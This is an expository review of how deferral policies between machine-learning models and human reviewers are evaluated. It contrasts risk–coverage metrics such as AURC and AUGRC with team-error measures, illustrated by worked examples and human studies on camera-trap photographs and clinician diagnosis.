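# Measuring deferral policies by team outcomes instead of risk–coverage curves

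## How deferral policies are scored with risk–coverage curves

A deferral policy is a rule for deciding, case by case, whether a machine-learning model or a human acts. Such policies suit jobs that a model can do only in part. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook and other online platforms, where an algorithm filters out clearly inappropriate posts and human moderators screen the rest. Mozannar and Sontag expect something similar in hospitals, with models that sort chest X-rays and support radiologists. Policies are usually compared using the risk–coverage curve, which measures the model's errors on the cases it keeps but not what the human does with the others.

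The model is a program trained on labelled examples to turn an input, such as a photograph of a cell, into an answer, such as "normal" or "abnormal". It also gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. This score is often the largest probability the model assigns to any of the possible answers. A threshold turns the score into a deferral policy. If the threshold is 0.9, an answer with confidence 0.97 stands, and a case with confidence 0.72 goes to a human. Raising the threshold gives the human more work and the model fewer chances to be wrong.

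### Deferring when unsure, and deferring to someone better

A policy that defers whenever the model's confidence is low is an instance of selective prediction (called selective classification when the answers are classes). *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the idea to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may reject a case for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This calculation does not include anyone who takes over the rejected cases.

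In learning to defer, a model can pass a decision to someone else, and its training takes that other decision-maker into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed the term in *Predict Responsibly*. Mozannar and Sontag defined the quantity to minimise as the model's errors on the cases it keeps plus the human's errors on the cases it passes on. They proved that the best policy defers a case exactly when the human is at least as likely as the model to get it right.

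The two rules can disagree. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its reading of a blurred image, this figure is accurate, and radiologists read such images correctly 60% of the time. Selective prediction with a threshold of 0.9 defers the image to the radiologists, while learning to defer leaves it to the model. If the model is instead 95% sure and the radiologists are right 99% of the time, selective prediction leaves the image to the model, while learning to defer sends it to the radiologists.

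Learning to defer gives the better rule, but it needs samples of human decisions, whereas selective prediction needs only the model's outputs and the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag note that their objective reduces to the one for selective prediction when deferring carries the same penalty in every case.

### From ten cases to a curve

Two fractions define the curve:

Coverage = cases the model keeps ÷ all cases

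Selective risk = errors among the cases the model keeps ÷ cases the model keeps

Suppose ten cases are ranked from the model's most confident to its least, and the model is wrong on ranks 5, 9 and 10. Each step down in the confidence threshold lets the model keep one more case.

| Cases kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% to 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
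| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

As coverage increases, the selective risk jumps at the fifth case, falls over the next three because the model answers them correctly, and then rises to 30%, the model's error rate across all cases. A manager who can tolerate a 12.5% error rate among the automated cases can see from the curve that the model can handle 80% of all cases.

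To compare systems without first fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the risk–coverage curve, AURC. In its commonest form it is the mean of the selective risks at all N levels of coverage:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N

For the ten cases, this gives an AURC of 0.116, where lower is better. Some papers integrate with the trapezoidal rule instead, which changes the value slightly, so AURC values from different papers are not always comparable.

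AUROC_f, the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly drawn right one, is more familiar than AURC, but it can improve when a model gets worse. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed this with an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images. Ding and colleagues simulated a worse model by counting the classifier's 300 least confident correct answers as wrong, which lowered accuracy to 92.3%. AUROC_f rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, because so many of the errors now ranked lowest in confidence, while AURC got 38% worse, as it should have. This makes AUROC_f a poor guide to which model to deploy, and Ding and colleagues recommended AURC for that reason.

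### Too much weight on a confident error

AURC has a defect of its own, which is that it weights errors very unevenly. An error adds to the selective risk at its own rank and at every larger coverage, each time divided by the number of cases kept. In a set of ten, an error on the most confident case adds 0.293 to AURC, one at rank 5 adds 0.085, and one at rank 10 adds 0.010. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed that, in general, AURC is an error rate in which each case has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is its percentile in the ranking, counted up from the least confident. The weights average to one but have no upper limit. In a test set of 10,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts almost ten times as much as one on a case of average weight.

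Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this breaks a minimum requirement for any such measure, which is that it should improve when either accuracy or the separation of right from wrong answers improves and the other stays the same. Suppose two systems each rank ten cases from most to least confident, and system A is wrong on ranks 1 and 10 while system B is wrong on ranks 4, 5 and 7. A is more accurate (80% against 70%) and separates its errors slightly better (an AUROC_f of 0.50 against 0.48). Yet B has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.242 against 0.303.

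Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Of two systems they compared there, the one with better accuracy and better separation had the worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes, out of 446 in all. They found that the images behind such mistakes were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC partly measured the quality of the labels in that comparison.

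This is consistent with an earlier proof by Ding and colleagues that, for systems of equal accuracy, the risk–coverage curve and the ROC curve agree on which system is better. The theorem applies only when one system's curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere. A single confident error makes the curves cross, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the areas under crossing curves.

### Generalized risk

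The repair that Traub and colleagues propose changes one denominator:

Generalized risk = errors among the cases the model keeps ÷ all cases

Generalized risk is the chance that a case is both kept and wrong, which is called a silent failure. In the original ten cases, it is 0 up to 40% coverage, 10% from 50% to 80%, 20% at 90% and 30% at 100%. It can never fall as coverage grows, because keeping more correct cases doesn't reduce the number of errors already kept. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is 0.075 using trapezoids, which means that 7.5% of the cases would be silent failures on average over all coverages.

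Taking a plain mean of the ten values instead of summing trapezoids gives 0.09, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) points out that the choice between the two methods can change a comparison.

AUGRC also has a closed form, in which acc is the model's accuracy over all cases:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

The two terms come from counting pairs. Once coverage is high enough to include an error, that error stays among the kept cases, so it adds to the area in proportion to the number of cases ranked below it. Some of those cases are correct answers that should have ranked above the error, and they make up the first term, which is the area added by poor ranking. The rest are other errors, and they make up the second term, which depends only on accuracy and would remain even under a perfect ranking.

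In the ten cases, acc is 0.7, and the three errors and seven correct answers form 21 pairs. The error has the lower confidence in 18 of them, so AUROC_f is 18/21 = 0.857. The first term is (1 − 0.857) × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.030 and the second is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, which again sum to 0.075. For systems A and B, the formula gives 0.100 and 0.155, which ranks the better system first.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. The rankings held up when they resampled the test data 500 times, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

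*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction on rare diseases, confirmed the formula to within 0.00001 on its own runs and identified a limitation of AUGRC. Two confidence scores from the same model have the same acc, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC_f does and adds no independent evidence. In one of the study's comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve, but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, although there was not enough data to confirm that gap.

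A deployed system runs at a single threshold. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk in that setting, where it is the probability that a patient's accepted result is wrong, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. It therefore makes sense to report a few points on the curve alongside the area under it. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image classification, at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

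### The curves in current research

Two years after that criticism, Albzour and Lam (2026) still used AURC as their primary endpoint in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They trained two image models to classify 917 pictures of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared the better model with an ensemble that averages both models' probabilities.

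| | Better single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| AURC, mean of five test folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but AURC halved, and it fell in all five folds. The curve therefore showed a difference between the systems that accuracy alone would have missed. AURC doesn't measure calibration, though, and the ensemble was worse calibrated. In a calibrated system, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. AURC can't detect whether this holds because it uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their values.

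The jump from 18.3% to 72.8% calls for more caution than the halved AURC because each percentage depends on the rank of one image, the system's most confident mistake. After the CIFAR-10 episode, one would want to check that image's label before basing a screening programme on the number. Albzour and Lam warn against reading it as a clinically validated threshold. They also point to the last row of the table, which shows that the ensemble missed more abnormalities. That is the more serious error in screening, but AURC counts all errors equally.

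Chemistry supplies a harder test. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, studied models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidates from a database. Their main ensemble put the right molecule first for only 13% of the test spectra. With a model so often wrong, AURC is high whatever the confidence score, and a comparison of raw areas says little about the score itself. They therefore report a relative AURC:

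relative AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) ÷ (AURC of a random ranking − AURC of a perfect ranking)

A relative value of zero means that all errors are at the bottom of the ranking, and a value of one means that the score ranks cases no better than random. In the ten-case example, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065 and a random one 0.300, so the relative value is 0.22. Because the relative value is a linear rescaling of AURC, it still puts too much weight on confident errors, the objection Traub and colleagues raise against an earlier normalised version.

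For that ensemble, uncertainty about which candidate was correct scored 0.35, while uncertainty about the molecular features that the model predicts before ranking the candidates scored 0.92, close to random. The errors were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the confidence score. The probability of the top candidate scored 0.37, so most of the benefit was available without the extra computation that the best score required.

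Jürgens and colleagues also used the curve to set a deferral policy. They used half of the test data to choose the threshold with the greatest coverage whose selective risk would stay below a target, with at most a 0.1% chance of failure. They then measured coverage and risk on the other half. The guarantee holds as long as new cases come from the same source as those used to choose the threshold.

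Researchers now use risk–coverage curves to evaluate language models too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the curves and AURC to scientific reasoning, and also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

Risk–coverage curves persist partly because they can be computed from a file of model outputs and correct answers, without human participants. Traub and colleagues timed AURC and AUGRC on 1,000 cases at under a thousandth of a second each. A laboratory can therefore compare dozens of confidence scores in an afternoon, and another with the same file can reproduce the results, though Zhou and colleagues caution that estimates from small samples are biased. Coverage, plotted on the horizontal axis, also has a practical meaning. Ding and colleagues treat it as a measure of cost because every deferred case triggers an expensive procedure, such as an expert's examination.

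Risk–coverage curves do not measure how well deferred cases are reviewed. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, reports both AURC and AUGRC. It assigned deferred images to a separate pathway for review by radiologists and counted them as neither diagnosed nor correctly classified.

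## What the curve assumes about the human, and when its ranking fails

A deferred case still ends in a decision, and that decision can be wrong. To count all the errors, add the human's errors on the deferred cases to the model's errors on the cases it keeps. Dividing by the total number of cases gives the error rate of the team:

Team error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × human error on deferred cases

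The product of coverage and selective risk is exactly the generalized risk that Traub and colleagues proposed, which still leaves out the human's errors.

Waiting for a human can also do harm, even if the answer is right when it comes. Let d be the average harm from delay per deferred case, on a scale where one wrong answer counts as 1. Then:

Team cost = generalized risk + (1 − coverage) × (human error on deferred cases + d)

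If the wait does as much harm as a wrong answer in one deferred case out of 50, d is 0.02.

A risk–coverage curve shows neither the human's error rate nor d, so anyone who uses it to choose a policy for a team has to make assumptions about the human.

### The assumptions

Ranking policies by the model's errors alone gives the right order for the team if the following hold:

- The human is always right on deferred cases, or is wrong equally often whichever cases a policy defers.
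- The human decides deferred cases in the same way as when working alone on all cases.
- The human answers at once.
- The human never has more cases than they can handle.
- The situation doesn't change while the human decides.

If the human is always right and never late, team error equals generalized risk, so policies can be compared even when their coverage differs. Oracle-Model Collaborative AUC, a measure discussed by Traub and colleagues, is openly based on this ideal. It sets errors to zero past a threshold, as if an infallible reviewer had taken those cases. If the human is instead equally likely to be wrong on every case, the ranking holds only between policies that defer the same number of cases.

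Learning to defer reduces to selective prediction under the same assumption, that the human is equally likely to err on every case. Madras and colleagues considered this assumption unrealistic. They gave the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them.

### A reversal

This invented example shows how the ranking can fail. A hospital has 1,000 scans. The model would get 60 wrong, and a radiologist working alone would get 50 wrong.

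| Type of scan | Cases | Model errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Blurred images | 100 | 12 | 26 |
| Children | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Routine | 700 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 50 |

Policy A defers the rare diseases and the blurred images, where the model does worst. Policy B defers the rare diseases and the children's scans, where the radiologist does better than the model. Both have a coverage of 80%.

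| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors on 800 kept cases | 8 | 16 |
| Selective risk | 1% | 2% |
| Human errors on 200 deferred cases | 40 | 16 |
| Human error on deferred cases | 20% | 8% |
| Team errors | 48 | 32 |

Policy A is twice as good as policy B on the risk–coverage curve, but the team makes a third fewer errors with B. Switching from A to B returns the blurred images to the model and sends the children's scans to the radiologist, which adds 8 model errors and removes 24 human ones. Selective prediction would produce policy A from a well-calibrated model, and learning to defer would produce policy B.

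Policy A looks reasonable to the hospital because the team makes two fewer errors than the radiologist alone, and the radiologist reads only a fifth of the cases. Compared with full automation, it prevents 12 errors but requires 200 deferrals, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty for delay, d, exceeds 0.06. For B the limit is 0.14.

### When the ranking is safe

The curve ranks two policies correctly if they have equal coverage, equal human error on the deferred cases and equal delay. Small departures from equality may not matter. At equal coverage and delay, the policy with the lower selective risk remains the better one as long as its extra human error on deferred cases is less than:

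(difference in selective risk) × coverage ÷ (1 − coverage)

For A and B, the ranking can withstand a difference in human error of 4 points (1 percentage point × 0.8 ÷ 0.2), but the actual difference was 12 points. At 95% coverage, the same one-point advantage in selective risk would withstand a difference of 19 points, so the ranking is less sensitive to differences in human error when few cases are deferred.

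These conditions concern two policies at chosen thresholds. They don't rescue the area under the curve, which can mislead even if the human is equally accurate on every case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who sees each of the model's recommendations and either accepts it or solves the case without it. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. They assumed that the person has the same accuracy, a, on every case, trusts the model's confidence and always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. Such a person accepts a recommendation when:

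confidence ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Even someone who never makes mistakes should then accept an answer with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, because checking it isn't worth the effort. Below the threshold, the person redoes the work, so the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's outcome. AURC and AUGRC still count errors on those cases because they average over every coverage up to 100%.

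Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the team's expected payoff, with mixed results. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a linear model trained this way lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy but raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. However, expected payoff depends on the model's own predicted probabilities. When they scored the decisions as right or wrong instead, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Both payoffs rose on a synthetic dataset they had designed to illustrate the effect. The most accurate model need not be the best teammate, but these experiments are weak evidence that the proposed training produces a better one.

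### Scoring the team with recorded answers

Researchers who study learning to defer can fairly say that they already score the whole system. They usually do so using human labels recorded earlier, from people working without the AI.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) divided photographs of the retina between doctors and an algorithm. Several doctors had independently graded each photograph for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and the algorithm's was 4% when it graded every photograph. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so it could safely grade those without a doctor.

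Part of the gain came from giving the remaining photographs more attention. If a clinic has capacity for one reading per photograph and automates half of them, it can read each of the others twice. Raghu and colleagues therefore wrote human error as a function of the case and the effort spent on it. They ranked cases by expected human error minus expected algorithm error and automated those with the largest difference. Human error on a deferred case then depends on how many other cases the policy defers, which the curve cannot represent.

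Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, turned the approach into a benchmark. Each test case comes with a correct answer, a model's answer and a human's answer. The final answer is the model's if the policy keeps the case and the human's if the policy defers it. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. To draw a curve, they varied the threshold on the policy's deferral score and plotted team accuracy against coverage.

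A plot of team accuracy against coverage starts at the human's accuracy at 0% coverage and ends at the model's at 100%. For the invented scans, these would be 95% and 94%. At 80% coverage, policy A would reach 95.2% and policy B 96.8%, so the reversal is easy to see. In the benchmark, too, team accuracy often peaked between the two extremes, where it was higher than the human or the model achieved alone.

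The benchmark also gives direct evidence against the assumption of equal human error. One of the methods has a setting that moves it from behaving like selective prediction to adapting fully to the human. Mozannar and colleagues found that human accuracy on the deferred cases was lowest at the selective-prediction end. Deferral based only on the model's confidence tended to select cases that were hard for people too.

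Training a model to complement a human can also make it look worse on a risk–coverage curve. Mozannar and colleagues warn that such a model may have a high error rate on the cases it defers. Those errors don't affect the team while the human handles these cases, but they all count against the model at full coverage.

The table shows how much ignoring the human matters in practice. It compares selective prediction with the best of six learning-to-defer methods on some of the benchmark's tasks. Choosing the best method after seeing the results favours learning to defer.

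| Task | Human answers | Team accuracy, selective prediction | Team accuracy, best learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with a perfect solution | Simulated | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Photographs, expert who knows 5 of 10 classes | Simulated | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | Recorded | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| Photographs, CIFAR-10H | Recorded | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | Recorded | 92.6% | 92.4% |
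| Noisy photographs, ImageNet-16H (noise level 110) | Recorded | 80.9% | 80.2% |

The large gaps are all on tasks with simulated humans. On the nine tasks with recorded human answers, selective prediction came first on four and was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best method. Mozannar and colleagues advise practitioners to start with a simple method that estimates the human's chance of error and compares it with the model's. In their results, that method beat selective prediction on only three of the nine tasks.

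This is the best evidence in the curve's favour, since a policy that knows nothing about the human did nearly as well as policies trained on human answers. But the 1.4-point gap on the X-rays means 16% more errors, and each method ran at its own operating point, so some may have used more human work than others. Mozannar and colleagues' formula allows an extra penalty for each deferred case, much like d, but their main experiments leave it out.

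### Two extensions from 2026

One possible reason for the small gaps is that the people in these datasets knew little that the model didn't. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) consider any advantage from information the model lacks to be negligible in ImageNet-16H, which contains 28,997 classifications by 145 participants, because computer vision already outperforms people on such photographs. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, by contrast, may know a lot about the patient that a model doesn't.

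Nalisnick and colleagues analysed what information about the human a deferral rule needs, assuming that the human and the model are each calibrated over some grouping of the cases, coarse or fine. They proved that a rule that estimates the human's accuracy minimises team error only if its own groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the finer the groups may have to be. In the extreme, the rule would need to use so much of the human's knowledge that the human might become unnecessary.

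If the human has information that the system lacks, some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of scan. For half of these patients the doctor also has notes that make her right 95% of the time, and for the other half she is right 55% of the time. Her average is 75%, so a rule based only on the scans never defers, and the team is right 80% of the time. A rule whose input also showed which patients had useful notes would defer those cases, and the team's accuracy would rise to 87.5%. Better training cannot close this gap if the rule's input doesn't show which patients have useful notes.

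Nalisnick and colleagues proved these results about deferral but checked them only in small simulations. Their experiments with recorded human answers study a different kind of team, in which a formula merges the human's and the model's answers. They also say that their static assumptions don't cover a human and a model that adapt to each other over time.

Standard learning to defer also treats the information the human receives as fixed. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose both who decides a case and what extra information that expert receives. The policy incurs one penalty for using the expert and another for providing the information, and it must choose before seeing that information. An expert who does worse than others without extra information can then be the best choice, if the information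 prevents enough errors to outweigh its penalty. When deferring to people, the policy would also choose which test results or records to show the reviewer.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the idea on fact-checking and fraud detection. Their method had the lowest average cost, counting errors and fees together, at every fee level they tried. The margins over the closest standard alternative were modest, for example 0.576 against 0.584 on fact-checking and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud detection. Every expert in these tests was an AI model. This matters because a person who has already judged a case, unlike a program, can't judge it afresh with different information.

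### What recorded answers leave out

Recorded answers show who was wrong on which case, so we no longer have to assume that the human is equally likely to be wrong on every case. This improves on the risk–coverage curve and would be enough for choosing between A and B, but the quality of the answers still needs checking.

In the benchmark's hate-speech and X-ray data, the correct answer is a consensus of several annotations, and the human's answer is one of those annotations, picked at random. Someone whose vote helps form a consensus will agree with it more often than an outsider would. If three people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time. The other recorded datasets avoid this problem by using separate human answers.

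Some benchmarks use only simulated people. Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining records of real decisions, so they simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Such simulations can show that a method exploits a weakness built into the simulated human, as in the first two rows of the comparison above, but not how common that weakness is among real reviewers.

A related problem is that answers pooled from many people may not show which cases a particular person finds hard. Madras and colleagues argue that a policy doesn't need data on the particular person who will receive its cases, because decision-makers tend to make similar errors. Pooled data may be good enough for a large platform with hundreds of moderators, but at a small hospital with two radiologists, the results depend on which cases those two find hard.

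The remaining assumptions concern what happens when someone receives the cases live, and recorded answers are little better than the curve at capturing this. Mozannar and colleagues represent the human as a fixed function that gives the same answer whatever the policy does. The people who gave the recorded answers saw an ordinary mix of easy and hard cases and had no model to rely on. A reviewer who receives only deferred cases sees mostly hard ones and knows that the model declined to answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether this changes people's decisions.

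Mozannar and colleagues favour deferral over showing people the model's answer as a second opinion, because earlier studies found that people rely too much on such advice when it is wrong. A reviewer who never sees the model's answer can't copy it, so recorded human answers should fit this design better than one with visible advice. But Raghu and colleagues point out that a clinic might well show the algorithm's prediction on deferred cases too, which would change human error in a way they consider hard to model in advance.

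These benchmarks also ignore the time and effort that deferrals demand of a human, because they only look up recorded answers. Mozannar and colleagues allow a cap on the share of cases that a policy may defer, to reflect limited human time. But a cap of 20% treats 200 deferrals spread over a day the same as 200 in a single hour, although only the second is likely to create a queue. A fixed penalty per deferral has the same weakness, because it doesn't rise as the queue grows.

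These omissions hardly matter for some work. A retinal photograph looks the same an hour later, and a doctor who grades a batch of photographs for a screening programme works in much the same way as the doctors whose grades Raghu and colleagues reused, so recorded answers are a reasonable basis for choosing a policy. Recorded answers are less suitable for air traffic control, because two aircraft on converging courses keep moving while the controller works out what the system has handed over. An instruction that would have been correct at the moment of deferral may be wrong by the time the controller gives it.

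## How people decide once a machine has handed them a case

Using recorded human labels assumes that people decide a deferred case as they would alone. Two experiments with live participants tested this assumption, and it failed in both. In one, lay people looked at photographs that a model had deferred, and a deferral notice made them slightly more accurate. In the other, hospital clinicians treated patients about whom a model had withheld some of its predictions, and they missed more treatments that patients needed.

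### Wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten pictures are empty because wind or heat triggered the camera. An ensemble of models scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal, and the policy defers pictures whose scores fall in a band where the ensemble is less reliable than a person. Bondi and colleagues set the band using recorded human labels, and chose a version that defers about 1% of pictures. They estimate that this cuts a month's reviewing from 302 hours to about three.

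The policy deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test pictures. The ensemble was right on 97.8% of the pictures the policy kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred.

Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the deferred pictures, asking whether each picture contained an animal. Beforehand, they explained the model and the idea of deferral, and participants practised on ten pictures with the model's help. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers assigned pictures to these four conditions at random. Participants did not know that the model had deferred all 80.

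| Message shown with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The two approximate values come from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Accuracy was 60.4% on pictures with a notice and 57.4% on those without. It was 57.8% on pictures with a prediction and 60.2% on those without. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the gap between the notice alone and no message. The notice and the prediction did not interact significantly, so the notice seems to help whether or not the prediction is shown.

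Bondi and colleagues believe that the notice led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. This is a conjecture, since they leave collecting response times to later studies. The design also allows for the possibility that people looked less carefully at pictures without a notice. Participants had learned that the model defers pictures it is unsure of, so they may have assumed the others were easy. Either effect would produce the same gap, but only extra care on marked pictures would make people better than they are when working alone.

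For this policy, the wording of the notice has very little effect on the team outcome. A gain of 3.5 percentage points on the 1,297 deferred pictures prevents about 45 errors, while the ensemble makes about 3,300 on the pictures it keeps. The wording would matter more for a policy that defers a fifth of its cases.

### When the model's prediction is on the screen

When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly. On those it had misclassified, they were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

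When people saw the model's prediction without a notice, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9% on pictures the model had got wrong, and rose by only 5.1 points on pictures it had got right. Bondi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could change few answers. Showing a prediction also raised agreement with the model more among low-confidence answers (11.6 points) than among high-confidence ones (4.5 points).

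Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 pictures so that animals found, animals missed, empty pictures recognised and false alarms were equally common among the model's answers. This fixed the model's accuracy at 50%, so these figures are not natural error rates. People with a deferral notice beat the model by 12 points. On all the deferred pictures, the model was right 57.7% of the time. People would do a little better on that mix too, since they find the same pictures easy as the model does, but their lead would shrink to about 5 points.

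The balanced sample also exaggerates the harm from showing predictions. If correct predictions add 5.1 points and wrong ones take away 8.7, predictions help once the model is right on more than 63% of deferred cases:

5.1 × 0.63 ≈ 8.7 × 0.37

In the experiment, where the model was right on half the pictures, the loss was 1.8 points. At the natural rate of 57.7%, it would be about 0.7 points. Showing the model's predictions might even help under a more cautious policy, which also defers many cases the model would get right. These projections are rough, because the gain and the loss would change with different pictures.

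Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. The notice helped both of them, although combining the messages had a somewhat different effect. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern they found, in which notices help and predictions hurt, to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

### Patients with three possible diagnoses

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied a task that requires several answers per case. Patients with acute respiratory failure, which appears as shortness of breath, may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of them. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A model scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 dividing unlikely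 from likely.

The clinician made every decision in this study, and the model either showed a prediction as advice or withheld it. This is a looser kind of deferral than in the camera-trap policy, where no person sees the pictures the model does not defer.

Jabbour and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. They wrote up 45 real patients as short case descriptions (vignettes) with a history, test results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. Each clinician worked through nine vignettes, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. Clinicians in the deferral group first had to confirm they understood that this message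 did not mean the model had predicted that the condition was absent.

The mechanism used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so it could not exist in a hospital. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), it withheld 28, spread over 23 patients. About 11% of these were correct, which Jabbour and colleagues included on purpose because no real mechanism would withhold only mistakes. Some incorrect predictions were evidently still shown, since they report 91% accuracy for the 107 visible ones, although they describe the mechanism as withholding every incorrect prediction.

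Using the known diagnoses separates how clinicians react to a deferral from how well a system can detect its own errors. It also means the results come from a far better mechanism than anyone could deploy, because a rule based on the model's confidence would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the mechanism marked. A dagger means the figure differs significantly from the one without AI.

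| | No AI | All predictions shown | Marked predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50%† | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55%† | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41%† | 42%† |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53%† | 62% |
| False positive diagnoses | 28% | 44%† | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points. In an earlier study led by Jabbour, systematically biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

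Withholding those predictions brought false positives back to their rate without AI, but missed treatments stayed high, at 42% compared with 31% without AI. If clinicians had handled a deferred condition as they would have alone, both rates should have returned to their levels without AI.

### How firm is the rise in missed treatments?

The increase from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the primary outcome Jabbour and colleagues had registered was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely, from 53% to 62%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but not significantly. Like the increase to 42%, this points towards more misses. That agreement is some reassurance, though both measures come from the same people judging the same patients.

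Withholding predictions increased missed treatments only relative to having no AI, because clinicians who saw every prediction already missed 41% of needed treatments. On these figures, a hospital that already shows its clinicians every prediction would reduce unneeded treatment by withholding predictions, and missed treatment would stay the same. The significance tests compare each AI group with the clinicians' performance without AI. Jabbour and colleagues report no test of the difference between 55% and 50% accuracy, so the claim that withholding partly restores treatment accuracy rests on the estimates alone.

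Every clinician treated the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or impatience later in the survey could also have contributed to the misses. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, which is consistent with this explanation. But on the conditions with visible and mostly correct predictions, misses fell slightly, from 15% to 13% in the group that saw every prediction and 11% in the deferral group. This is evidence against a general decline in care, although good advice could have masked one.

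Those other conditions also belong in the team outcome. Treatment accuracy on them rose from 76% without AI to 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% with deferral. Weighting the two sets by their 28 and 107 predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with deferral. Deferral therefore gave the best result if every error counts the same. Jabbour and colleagues warn that errors may not count the same, because failing to treat respiratory failure can do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

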